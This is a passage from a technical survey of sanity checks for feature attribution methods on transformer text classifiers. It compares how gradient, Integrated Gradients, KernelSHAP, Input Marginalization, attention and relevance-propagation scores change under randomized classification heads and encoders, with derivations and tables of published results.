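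$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1.23} .$$

If the lengths typically vary by a factor of 2.7 ($\tau = 1$), the correlation is 0.45, close to what Sundararajan and Taly found for the digits. If they vary by only about 20% ($\tau = 0.2$), the correlation is 0.03. The multiplier makes attributions look alike only when some inputs are much larger than others, which is true of pixels but not necessarily of embeddings.

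Besides cancellation in the signed sum, Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons why the multiplier matters less in text. It has a small variance, and embedding dimensions lack the strong spatial structure of images. The small variance is the more convincing reason. Summing removes the pattern across a token's entries, but the typical size of the sum still grows with the length of $x_i - b_i$. If that length differed greatly between two tokens, cancellation alone would not remove the difference.

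Cancellation also doesn't explain why the signed similarities were near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that on the Inception image classifier, where attributions aren't summed over embedding dimensions, the Spearman correlation also fell to about zero after the first randomization step, with and without the multiplier. The two versions differed on images in structural similarity, which compares small patches of two pictures. It was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without it, and the bare gradients looked random from the third step on. On images, the global version therefore fails the test by structural similarity but passes it by signed rank correlation.

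Structural similarity has no direct counterpart for a sentence, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues used cosine similarity for text. Their claim that attributions are more sensitive to weights in text than in images rests partly on this change of measure. They don't report a fairer comparison, which would use the absolute values of the scores and the same rank correlation for both text and images.

### Random heads on four encoders

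Zafar and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each) and four datasets. The datasets were financial news headlines (22 words on average), SST-2 (19), full film reviews from IMDB (227), and short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions (61). For each of the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, they computed attributions for 1,000 test texts.

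Zafar and colleagues did not randomize the encoder, which had learned rather little about the task. They fine-tuned either none of its layers or the last two, whichever worked better, so at least ten of BERT's twelve layers kept their pretrained weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used default settings, which normally update the whole network.

Zafar and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and the unknown-word token as a baseline, and KernelSHAP with a little over 2,048 altered versions of each text. SmoothGrad's default noise level gave almost the same attributions as the plain gradient, so they tried four levels and kept the one with the best tokens-to-flip percentage.

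The table below averages the overlaps they published between the top quarters of tokens in the trained and the randomized model.

| Method | Mean Jaccard@25% | Mean without RoBERTa on IMDB | Range without RoBERTa on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44–0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.37–0.63 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.14–0.45 |

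An overlap of 0.69 means the two models share about 82% of their top tokens, and an overlap of 0.25 means they share about 40%. Unrelated rankings would share 25% (an overlap of 0.14). The gradient therefore clearly fails this version of the test. Integrated Gradients also fails, but by less, and KernelSHAP is slightly above chance on average.

The overlap of 0.85 for RoBERTa on IMDB distorts the KernelSHAP average. A random head that predicts the same class for every review doesn't fully account for it, because KernelSHAP explains a score, which can vary even when the predicted class stays the same. The overlap is also well above the 0.50 that two separately trained RoBERTa models reached on the same reviews. Setting this combination aside is safer until someone repeats the test with other random heads.

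*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by largely the same group, repeated the head-only test and compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences. With KernelSHAP, the overlap between the trained and the randomized model was lower for sentences than for tokens in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were with RoBERTa, one of them again on IMDB. The group took this as evidence that sentence attributions are more robust.

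A different chance level may explain much of this. For BERT on IMDB, the top quarters had no sentence in common for 49% of the reviews. But a 227-word review has only about 12 sentences, so its top quarter contains three, and two random choices of three sentences have none in common 38% of the time. With Integrated Gradients, sentences instead did worse than tokens on this test.

### Why gradient norms could survive a new head

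Zafar and colleagues replaced less than half a percent of BERT's weights, so an attribution could stay much the same because it depends on the weights they left unchanged. A method that fails their test may therefore still be explaining the model. Sarpong and Commey repeat the usual conclusion that a failing method is not explaining the model, which makes sense when all the weights have been replaced.

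The input multiplier cannot be the main reason for the high overlaps, because the plain gradient has no multiplier and had the highest overlap of the four methods. If the multiplier were responsible, Integrated Gradients, which uses it, should have had a higher overlap than the gradient, but its overlap was 0.19 lower.

The encoder's Jacobian is a more likely explanation. Neither group proposes it or tests it directly, so it is a hypothesis, supported here by a derivation. As shown earlier, when the head's gradient $h$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, the token's gradient $g_i = J_i^\top h$ has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2\|J_i\|_F^2$. The encoder therefore determines which tokens have long gradients on average.

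The argument still holds for Zafar and colleagues' head, which has a hidden layer of rectifier units that are active only when their input is positive. Reversing the sign of a random unit's incoming weights and bias turns an active unit into an inactive one, and the two versions are equally likely. On average, half the units are therefore inactive, which halves the variance of $h$ in every direction. The result is only approximate because Zafar and colleagues explain the class that the model predicts, which depends on the random head.

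The average is not enough, because a single random head could still scramble the ranking. How much it does depends on how many directions of the encoder's output the token affects. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the singular values of $J_i$, which measure how strongly the token acts in each direction. The effective number of directions is

$$r_i = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4} .$$

If $h$ is normally distributed, the squared length of $g_i$ has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/r_i}$. For a token that acts equally in 50 directions, this is 20%, or about 10% for the length. A token with twice the Jacobian norm of another would then almost always have the longer gradient. If the token acts in only one direction, the relative standard deviation of the squared length is 141%, and the ranking would be much less stable.

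The result differs for gradient times input, $g_i \cdot x_i = h^\top J_i x_i$, which keeps the signs. Over random heads, a token's score has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\|J_i x_i\|^2$. The score depends on only one direction, $J_i x_i$, and reversing $h$ reverses the score.

The toy classifier shows both effects. Its weights $(2, -1)$ serve as the trained head, and $(-1, 1)$ as the random one. Before the head, we add an encoder that multiplies the two entries of each embedding by $(3, 2)$ for "superb", $(1, 2)$ for "thin" and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for "plot".

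| | Gradient norm, trained head | Gradient norm, random head | Gradient times input, trained head | Gradient times input, random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 6.3 | 3.6 | 16 | −7 |
| thin | 2.8 | 2.2 | −4 | 3 |
| plot | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.25 |

The words rank in the same order under both heads when scored by norm, but the order reverses between heads when they are scored with signs. For the same network and random head, a tester would therefore report a failure using norms and a large change using signed scores.

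Taking absolute values of the signed scores also restores the original order here, but this should be less reliable in a real model. Suppose tokens typically differ in sensitivity by a factor of two ($\tau = 0.7$) and each acts in about ten directions. If the random fluctuations are independent between tokens, the log gradient norms under two random heads correlate at about 0.9. The log magnitudes of gradient times input correlate at only 0.28, because each score depends on one random number instead of ten. These assumed values are illustrative, since neither group measured $r_i$ or the spread of the Jacobian norms.

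Binder makes a related argument for images. If the layers left unrandomized don't respond to a feature, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful attribution must give that feature a score near zero before and after randomization. In Jacobian terms, this is the case $J_i = 0$. Binder and his co-authors kept the first 12 layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. Their attributions still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still gave little importance to a lake surface and grass. They conclude that a faithful method's attributions can change only to a limited extent in such a test.

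The derivation describes random heads, but Zafar and colleagues compared a random head with a trained one. Training may give the head a direction that makes sentiment words affect the output far more than their Jacobian norms would suggest, which would lower the overlap. An overlap of 0.69 suggests that this happens to some extent, but that the pretrained encoder still largely determines which tokens rank highest. That would also fit the Nokia headline, whose top eight tokens were the same under both heads.

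Zafar and colleagues suggest three other causes for the behaviour they observed: several words in a review may support the same class, neural networks can remain confident after losing most of a text, and removing words produces inputs unlike anything in training. These could explain why two trained models rank tokens differently, but they don't obviously explain why a trained model and a random head share 82% of their top tokens.

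The hypothesis would also explain why the L2 norm does well in other evaluations. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses the L2 norm of the gradient to explore datasets because Bastings and colleagues had found it the most faithful method for locating planted markers in BERT. Fine-tuning on texts where a marker decides the label probably makes the encoder itself more sensitive to the marker, which increases that token's Jacobian norm. The gradient norm would then find the marker, and for the same reason its attributions would stay similar if the head were replaced.

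The hypothesis doesn't directly explain why Integrated Gradients overlapped less than the plain gradient. One possibility is that multiplying each entry by $x_i - b_i$ gives a few large entries most of the weight, so the norm averages over fewer random directions. Another is that the rectifier units pass through many states between the baseline and the input, and the gradients of a random head partly cancel along that path.

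### KernelSHAP keeps its signs

KernelSHAP had by far the lowest overlap in Zafar and colleagues' experiment, but this does not show that removing words gives better explanations than taking gradients, because the comparison also changed the treatment of signs. Zafar and colleagues used norms for the gradient methods, whereas KernelSHAP's scores have signs, and they describe ranking tokens from the highest score down without mentioning absolute values. If they ranked by signed scores, a high rank for KernelSHAP means that the token supports the predicted class, whereas for the gradient methods it means only that the token has a strong effect.

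With a linear head, an exact Shapley value has the same form as gradient times input. Let $\Phi_i$ be the average change in the encoder's output vector from adding token $i$ to the text. The token's Shapley value is then $h \cdot \Phi_i$, where $h$ is the head's weight vector. This value has mean zero under a random head and changes sign when $h$ does. KernelSHAP scores should therefore change substantially in this test, even if their magnitudes barely change.

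If attribution signs reverse for some texts, the highest-ranked tokens should become the lowest-ranked, and the two top quarters should share no tokens. This seems to happen in *More Than Words*, where the token overlap between the trained and the randomized BERT was zero for 8% of IMDB reviews. Unrelated rankings would almost never produce this in a long text. The chance that two random top quarters of a 100-token text share no tokens is less than 1 in 4,000, and the average IMDB review is more than twice that long.

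The randomized models' accuracies on SST-2 provide weaker evidence. Three of the four random heads put most sentences in the wrong class, and their KernelSHAP overlaps were 0.14, 0.22 and 0.23. DistilRoBERTa's head happened to classify 80% correctly, and its overlap was the highest at 0.33. Signed scores would produce this pattern, but there are only four models, and the IMDB results don't show it.

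Removal methods also do well on other kinds of data. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that they reliably passed cascading randomization on a network that predicts wine quality from tabular data and on three image classifiers. The paper connects this to a theorem that small changes to a model can change these attributions only slightly. But the theorem does not guarantee that a large change to the model produces a large change in the attributions. Some correlations were undefined because the randomized model gave every feature the same score.

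These results support the view that KernelSHAP depends on the weights, but they don't show that it depends on them more than gradient methods do. A fair comparison on text would either rank tokens by the absolute value of the KernelSHAP score or give the gradient methods a signed reduction. The hypothesis predicts that the first change would raise KernelSHAP's overlap, and that the second would lower the average signed correlation for the gradient methods to about zero.

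### Crossing the reductions with the randomizations

A direct test of the explanation would use both reductions with both randomizations on the same models. Existing studies already provide parts of this design. The first two steps of Kokhlikyan and colleagues' cascade replaced only the output layer and the pooling layer below it, which amounts to head-only randomization, and their signed attributions were already dissimilar at that point. The two groups' results therefore differ even when both leave the encoder unchanged, so the choice of randomization cannot be the whole explanation.

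| | Only the head is random | The encoder is random too |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | High overlap (Zafar and colleagues) | Not reported by either group; should fall towards the overlap between two randomized copies |
| Signed sum | Median near zero (Kokhlikyan and colleagues) | Median near zero (Kokhlikyan and colleagues) |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | Not reported by either group; should show some similarity | Not reported by either group; should fall towards the level of two randomized copies |

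The most informative missing result is the overlap for the L2 norm with a randomized encoder. Zafar and colleagues suggested randomizing the pretrained part of the model in future work. If the overlap falls sharply, the gradient norm depends on what the encoder learned, and its failure in the head-only test is little evidence about the method as a whole. If the overlap stays near 0.69, the trained encoder's Jacobian does not explain the similarity, which must come from something both randomizations leave unchanged, such as the architecture or the embedding table.

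One informal result suggests it would fall. *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (2022) explains why BERT rates two product descriptions as similar by highlighting pairs of matching words. With pretrained weights, the method highlighted types of fabric and clothing, such as "denim" and "jeans". With random weights, it highlighted connecting words such as "and", unimportant pairs such as "cuffs" and "pleats", and in one example two full stops. But this was a visual comparison of a few selected examples, for a different task and a different attribution method.

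With 1,000 sentences, 20 random draws and two kinds of randomization, the experiment would need about 40,000 backward passes through BERT for the plain gradient, which would take less than an hour on one modern graphics card. The tester should hold the explained class fixed and compare both reductions by the same rank correlation, averaged with and without its sign.

Defining each method by its formula would also help. *GlobEnc* (2022), for example, multiplies the gradient and the embedding elementwise and takes the L2 norm of the result. The paper calls this gradient times input, but the scores are unsigned, and a random head should affect them much as it affects the plain gradient norm. Bastings and colleagues list other reductions in use, including the mean absolute value, which should behave like the L2 norm, and the plain mean, which should behave like the signed sum.

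They also note that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured whether it matters if the gradient is taken of the logit or the probability. For a classifier with a single sigmoid output, the choice cannot change how tokens rank by gradient or by gradient times input, because converting the logit to a probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive number. The choice could matter for Integrated Gradients, where that number changes along the path, and for classifiers with more than two classes, where each class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

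## Word replacement, attention and relevance propagation under randomized weights

For some attribution methods, the formula largely determines the result of a randomization test in advance. Any part of the formula that does not involve the randomized weights is the same in the trained and randomized models. Input Marginalization, attention scores and relevance propagation all have such a part.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

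Leave-one-out deletes a word or replaces it with a filler token. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object that the altered sentence is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being favourable. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look more important than it probably is.

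Their method, Input Marginalization, replaces the word with others that would fit. It masks token $i$ and uses a pretrained BERT, which learned to fill in masked words, to get the probability $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ of each word $w$ given the rest of the sentence. It then runs the classifier on each filled-in sentence and averages the outputs:

$$m_i = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x \text{ with } w \text{ at position } i).$$

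The attribution is the difference in log odds between the original output and this average,

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1-m_i}.$$

BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues include only words with a probability above 0.00001.

The original word is one of the candidates, and often the most likely one. Let $p$ be the probability BERT gives the original word, and $q$ the classifier's average output with the other candidates, so $m_i = p f(x) + (1-p) q$. Suppose $p$ is 0.98 and the classifier returns 0.9 with the word and 0.2 without it. Then $m_i$ is 0.886, and the word's score is only about 0.21. Leave-one-out, measured in the same log odds, gives about 5.2.

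When the outputs are close together, the score is roughly $(1-p)$ times the difference in log odds between $f(x)$ and $q$. The factor $1-p$ comes from the BERT that suggests the words, which is separate from the classifier, so it stays the same even if the tester randomizes every weight in the classifier. A random head usually produces outputs near 0.5, where the approximation is good. With outputs of 0.55 and 0.45, for example, the predictable word scores 0.01, while leave-one-out gives 0.58.

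Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, identified this flaw. In a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963. All three words scored near zero with the trained classifier and after each of three randomizations, although people had marked words such as "hot" and "air" as important.

These are extreme cases. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess matched the original word for 49% of tokens in film-review sentences, 59% in e-SNLI (sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second) and 65% in a reading-comprehension dataset. When it matched, its average probability was 0.81 to 0.86. With a probability of 0.82, the word in the example above would score 1.4, low compared with 5.2 but not near zero.

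A predictable word scores near zero for almost any moderately confident classifier, but not necessarily for one that is nearly certain. Pham and colleagues argue that if BERT predicts a word with probability 0.81, the word's attribution can be at most 0.19. That limit holds for the drop in probability, but the method uses log odds, which stretch differences near 0 and 1. If the classifier returned 0.999 instead of 0.9, the word that BERT predicts with probability 0.98 would score 4.1, about a third of the leave-one-out score of 12.

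### Input Marginalization with a random classification layer

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and e-SNLI, then gave the final classification layer new random weights. They did this for three classifiers per dataset and compared the attributions before and after. (They averaged over BERT's ten likeliest words, which hold 81% of the probability on SST-2 and 90% on e-SNLI.)

| | Leave-one-out | Input Marginalization |
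|---|---|---|
| Tokens changing sign, SST-2 | 71.4% ± 17.1 | 62.3% ± 17.8 |
| Tokens changing sign, e-SNLI | 56.1% ± 21.8 | 49.6% ± 20.4 |
| Mean absolute change, SST-2 | 0.46 ± 0.18 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| Mean absolute change, e-SNLI | 0.26 ± 0.14 | 0.16 ± 0.12 |

They count a larger change as better and conclude that Input Marginalization is consistently less sensitive to the classifier. The spreads are large compared with the differences. The sign changes are also weak evidence because two unrelated attributions would have different signs for about half of the tokens. Input Marginalization's 49.6% on e-SNLI is therefore what a complete loss of the original signs would produce. A rate well above half means that the new attributions tend to reverse the old ones.

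For a two-class model such as the SST-2 classifier, both methods have an expected rate of 50% on this measure if the explained class stays fixed. Negating the output weights turns $f$ into $1-f$ and $m_i$ into $1-m_i$, which reverses every score under both methods. The same symmetry makes the expected signed correlation zero. The rates of 71.4% and 62.3% probably depend mostly on which few heads were drawn.

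The absolute changes are better evidence, but they depend on the size of the original scores. Pham and colleagues report a mean absolute score of 0.22 for leave-one-out and 0.17 for Input Marginalization on film-review sentences, and 0.15 for both methods on e-SNLI. On the film reviews, the change is 2.1 times the mean score for leave-one-out and 1.8 times for Input Marginalization, so most of the gap between the methods disappears. On e-SNLI, the change is 1.7 times the mean for leave-one-out and 1.1 times for Input Marginalization, so the gap remains. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the e-SNLI result is more convincing than the film-review result.

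A more direct test would compare the magnitudes of the scores under two independent random heads. The factor $1-p$ should make them similar, just as bright pixels made Integrated Gradients maps similar. If the logarithm of $1-p$ has a standard deviation of 1.5 across tokens and the rest of the score behaves like an independent normal variable, the formula from the previous section gives a correlation of about 0.65 between log magnitudes. The 1.5 is only a guess, though the logarithm differs by 3.8 between a word with a probability of 0.98 and one with a probability of 0.1.

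The predictability of words also casts doubt on some of the original evidence for Input Marginalization. Kim and colleagues compared its scores with sentiment tags that people had given to individual words. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with Input Marginalization and 0.175 when a filler token replaced them, and Kim and colleagues took this as a sign of faithfulness. But neutral words may score low just because BERT can guess them. Pham and colleagues found that BERT recovered 41% of the words that people had highlighted in film reviews, compared with 49% of all words. In e-SNLI, the figures were 43% and 59%. The unmarked words were therefore more predictable, and Input Marginalization would tend to give them low scores regardless of how the classifier used them.

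Nevertheless, Input Marginalization found important words nearly as well as leave-one-out did. Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every SST-2 text and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out and to 76.2% with Input Marginalization, compared with 89.2% when they removed random words. The two methods did not differ significantly in the other five comparisons, which removed more words or replaced them with BERT's suggestions. Input Marginalization may have done well because the trained classifier was often very confident (above 0.999 in some of the paper's examples), so predictable words could still get high scores. If so, the test with random heads exaggerates a flaw that matters less for the trained model.

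A low score for a predictable word is not exactly an error, because Input Marginalization measures what a word adds compared with the other words that could have stood there. This comparison is sometimes useful. Kim and colleagues give the example of "bit", which makes "disappointing" milder than a word like "very" would. Their method gave "bit" a negative score for the unfavourable class, while replacement with a filler token did not. But when the score for "hot" is zero because BERT can easily predict the word, someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses "hot" learns almost nothing from it.

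Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the problem, but Pham and colleagues point out that when a word is highly predictable, BERT gives the remaining candidates almost no probability. The classifier would again be scoring unnatural sentences, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### Attention scores don't depend on the classification head

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which are unrelated to the classification head. Each attention head computes its own set of attention weights. The simplest attention attribution averages these weights over the attention heads of one layer. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, combines all the layers. As *GlobEnc* explains, it takes the average attention matrix $\bar A_\ell$ of each layer $\ell$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix to allow for the skip connection, and multiplies the results:

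$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \hat A_{L-1} \cdots \hat A_1 .$$

For a BERT classifier, the token scores are the row for the start marker, because the classification head reads that marker's final vector.

The formulas for raw attention and attention rollout do not include the weights of the classification head, so randomizing only the head leaves both unchanged. The rank correlation and the Jaccard overlap are both 1 for every text and every random head. In the test that Zafar and colleagues ran, this would count as a complete failure, a worse result than the plain gradient's.

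Attention scores describe how the encoder mixes information between tokens, but they cannot show which of that information the classification head uses. They are the same whether they are used to explain a review's high favourable score or its low unfavourable score. If two classifiers share a frozen encoder, and one predicts sentiment while the other predicts topic, attention gives both the same attributions for the same text. Attention would highlight words even for a head whose weights are all zero, which returns the same output for every text.

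Fine-tuning usually changes the encoder and therefore the attention weights, so the failure does not show that attention is independent of training. Testing whether attention depends on training requires randomizing the encoder.

The method in *GlobEnc* also leaves out the classification head. It accounts for the lengths of the vectors that attention mixes, the skip connections and the layer normalization, and combines the layers by rollout. Its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the L2 norm of gradient times input on SST-2, and 0.72 and 0.78 on two other datasets. Rollout with attention weights alone had a correlation of −0.11 on SST-2, or −0.24 when the identity matrix was mixed into the weights.

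The 0.77 means that a score computed without the head predicted most of the gradient's ranking, even though the gradient depends on the head. The Jacobian hypothesis in the previous section would lead us to expect this. This support is indirect because *GlobEnc* used no random heads, but it comes from a different method and a different set of models.

### Attention with a random encoder

A short calculation suggests that attention would pass a test that randomizes the whole encoder. BERT's usual initialization draws weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. For token vectors with 768 entries normalized to unit variance, the attention scores before the softmax then have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The attention weights therefore differ from uniform by roughly 30%, and by only about 9% after averaging over twelve heads. Their ranking is essentially noise, so its correlation with the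 trained model's ranking should be near zero.

Passing in this way would show that training has shaped the attention weights, but not that they explain the output, because almost any learned pattern would differ from a nearly uniform one.

The order in which the tester randomizes the layers also matters a great deal for attention rollout. Suppose, as a simplification, that within each layer every token attends to the others in the same way, with weights $v_\ell$. Multiplying out the formula gives the start marker's row as

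$$\tfrac12 v_1 + \tfrac14 v_2 + \tfrac18 v_3 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^L} v_L ,$$

plus a tiny remainder for the marker itself. The first layer determines half of the score, and the top three of twelve layers together determine less than 0.2%. In a cascading test from the output down, rollout would barely change until the last few steps. Tokens in a real model attend differently from each other, so the top layers matter more than this, but the imbalance is a good reason to randomize the whole encoder at once or start from the bottom.

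*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the linear layers of the attention modules in DeiT-small, an image transformer, from the top block downwards, and the maps from its own attention-based method broke down. This is limited evidence about text. The paper also judged the maps by eye and did not test plain attention weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized BERT's encoder but computed only Integrated Gradients.

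Even if attention clearly passed a randomization test, there would still be doubts about it as an explanation. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, tested layerwise attention tracing, which distributes one unit of relevance over the tokens using only attention weights. They deleted words in order of their scores on four sentiment datasets. Accuracy fell about as slowly as when they deleted random words, and much faster when they used gradient methods or relevance propagation. In this test, attention weights were little help in finding the words that the classifier needed, even though the weights of a trained BERT certainly differ from random ones.

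### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit distributes its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

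The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what bias terms absorb. For the toy classifier in the first section, LRP returns the same scores as gradient times input. Wu and Ong note that this equivalence also holds for deeper networks made of linear layers and rectifier units. LRP differs from gradient times input when it uses rules other than the basic one, such as rules that favour positive contributions.

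Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes two solutions. The older version of LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the vectors they average. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and then continues through the attention weights to the vectors that produced them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes AttnLRP as a baseline for language models, but uses it to score attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of tokens.

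LRP depends on the classification head, unlike attention, because it starts from the head's output. But the head affects only the first step. With a linear head and the basic rule, entry $k$ of the encoder's output vector $z$ receives the relevance $h_k z_k$, where $h_k$ is its weight in the head. After that, the encoder alone decides how to divide the relevance. The score of token $i$ is therefore

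$$R_i = \sum_k C_{ik}\, h_k z_k ,$$

where $C_{ik}$ is the share of entry $k$'s relevance that ends up at token $i$. Replacing the head changes every $h_k$ and leaves every $C_{ik}$ and $z_k$ as it was.

Reversing the head reverses every LRP score, as it does for gradient times input, so the expected signed correlation under head-only randomization is zero. Wu and Ong, however, sum the absolute values of relevance over each token's embedding entries. This discards the signs, so their version should behave more like a gradient norm and could look much more stable. LRP on text could therefore pass or fail the same test depending on how relevance is combined into a token score, as the gradient methods seem to.

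The shares $C_{ik}$ determine how much the pattern of magnitudes can change. A new head can highlight different words if different entries of $z$ pass their relevance to different tokens, but the tokens keep the same relative scores under any head if all entries distribute their relevance in nearly the same way.

Rules that use only positive contributions push LRP towards the second case. Suppose a network has two units per layer and each upper unit passes its relevance down in fixed positive shares, 80% and 20% from the first unit and 60% and 40% from the second. After three such layers, the first input receives 75.2% of the relevance if it all started at the first output unit and 74.4% if it all started at the second, so the starting point hardly matters. With negative shares, contributions can cancel and this convergence need not happen. Attention rollout also multiplies matrices without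 negative entries, which is why its top layers have so little influence.

The effect is strong for SplitLRP, a method for image classifiers in *Hidden Monotonicity*. SplitLRP rewrites a network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights and propagates relevance through both. *Hidden Monotonicity* randomized the last three layers of VGG16, which hold about nine tenths of its weights. The signed Spearman correlation between SplitLRP maps from before and after randomization was about 1.00, compared with 0.08 for gradient times input and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. The paper also attributes this result to the non-negative weights, although it describes the mechanism as exploding gradients that make changes in the final layers insignificant.

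This result does not carry over directly to LRP on text, because the paper did not include ordinary LRP in its randomization test and leaves adapting SplitLRP to transformers for future work. Binder and his co-authors used ordinary LRP in the VGG-16 experiment described earlier, and their maps also kept their main features when only the upper layers were random. The lower layers kept their trained weights in both experiments, so the maps could still depend heavily on what those layers had learned.

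For transformers, the comparison suggests that variants that strongly favour positive contributions deserve the most suspicion, because they may rank tokens nearly the same way for any head, even when the tester keeps the signs. The basic rule and AttnLRP allow negative shares, so a random head should be able to change which tokens stand out. A tester can check this without training anything, by computing the attributions of one text under two random heads and comparing them with the attributions under two random encoders.

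## How much attributions vary between equally trained models

Whether randomization has changed an attribution substantially depends partly on how much attributions vary between equally good models. Fine-tuning the same encoder twice on the same texts with different random seeds gives two classifiers that agree on nearly all predictions but whose attributions differ somewhat. Suppose the attributions computed before and after randomization overlap by 0.6. That is a substantial drop if the two trained classifiers' attributions overlap by 0.95, but if they overlap by 0.65, randomization has changed little more than a second training run would. A useful method should therefore give attributions that differ more between a trained and a random model than between two trained ones.

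### Two seeds and a random head

Zafar and colleagues ran what they call the different-initializations test on their 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. For each combination, they trained a second classifier with the same data, hyperparameters and schedule, but new starting weights for its head. The two classifiers gave the same prediction for 88 to 98% of test inputs, depending on the combination. On texts where the predictions matched, the researchers measured the overlap between the two classifiers' top quarters of tokens, ranked by attribution.

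The table lists their averages next to the overlaps with a random head. The third column is the share of above-chance overlap lost when a random head replaces the second trained model, with chance set at 0.14.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and random head | Above-chance overlap lost | Combinations where the two trained models overlap more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | none | 8 of 16 |
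| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 6% | 9 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 16% | 13 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 70% | 15 of 16 |

Only KernelSHAP clearly separates a second training run from a random head. The one exception is RoBERTa on IMDB, the combination with the suspicious random head. In the other 15 combinations, the gap is at least 25 points. For the gradient, a second training run changes the top tokens about as much as a random head does. Integrated Gradients falls in between. Its average gap is small but fairly consistent in direction, and all three exceptions involve RoBERTa.

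KernelSHAP probably benefits from keeping its signs, which a second trained head should mostly preserve and a random head often reverses. A signed reduction might therefore also distinguish a second trained head from a random one for the gradient methods. KernelSHAP's 0.65 also includes sampling noise, so its two trained models may agree better than that figure indicates.

### Problems with the comparison

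The design makes the random-head model look more similar to the first trained classifier than it should. The random-head model kept that classifier's encoder, including any fine-tuned layers, so its Jacobians $J_i$ were the same. The second trained classifier's Jacobians could differ because it had its own fine-tuned layers. Zafar and colleagues don't report which models had tuned layers, so the size of this bias is unknown.

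Putting the random head on the second classifier's encoder and comparing that model with the first classifier would remove this problem. Both comparisons would then involve the same two encoders and differ only in the head's training. This needs no additional training.

Each comparison keeps only the texts on which both models make the same prediction, so the two averages also come from different sets of texts. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues report that two trained BERT models agreed on 98% of IMDB reviews, while a trained model and its random-head copy agreed on 26%.

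As on SST-2, a random head can leave the classes well separated. In the same paper's task of detecting promotional Wikipedia articles, DistilRoBERTa reached 94% accuracy with one random head, against 96% for the trained model. Five other random heads scored between 6% and 71%, and 6% means almost perfect separation with the labels swapped. The encoder had evidently already separated most of the examples by class, so we should expect some similarity between the attributions.

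### Comparing activations instead of predictions

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, object to using predictions to decide whether two models are alike, since similar predictions can come from different reasoning. They compare the models' internal activations. For a text $x$ and two models $s$ and $p$, let $D_{\text{act}}$ be the distance between the activations and $D_{\text{attr}}$ the distance between the attributions. Rationale consistency is the Spearman correlation

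$$\rho\big(D_{\text{act}}(s,p,x),\; D_{\text{attr}}(s,p,x)\big)$$

over texts. It is high if attributions differ most where the activations differ most.

For each of three architectures (BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network), they trained five models with different seeds and added five randomly initialized ones, so that some pairs would be similar and others far apart. The results for BERT were modest:

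| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| LIME | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The convolutional network had a higher correlation, at 0.82 for the gradient norm on e-SNLI. Reducing gradient times input to its mean, which gives the same token ranking as a signed sum, removed the positive correlation on two of the three datasets.

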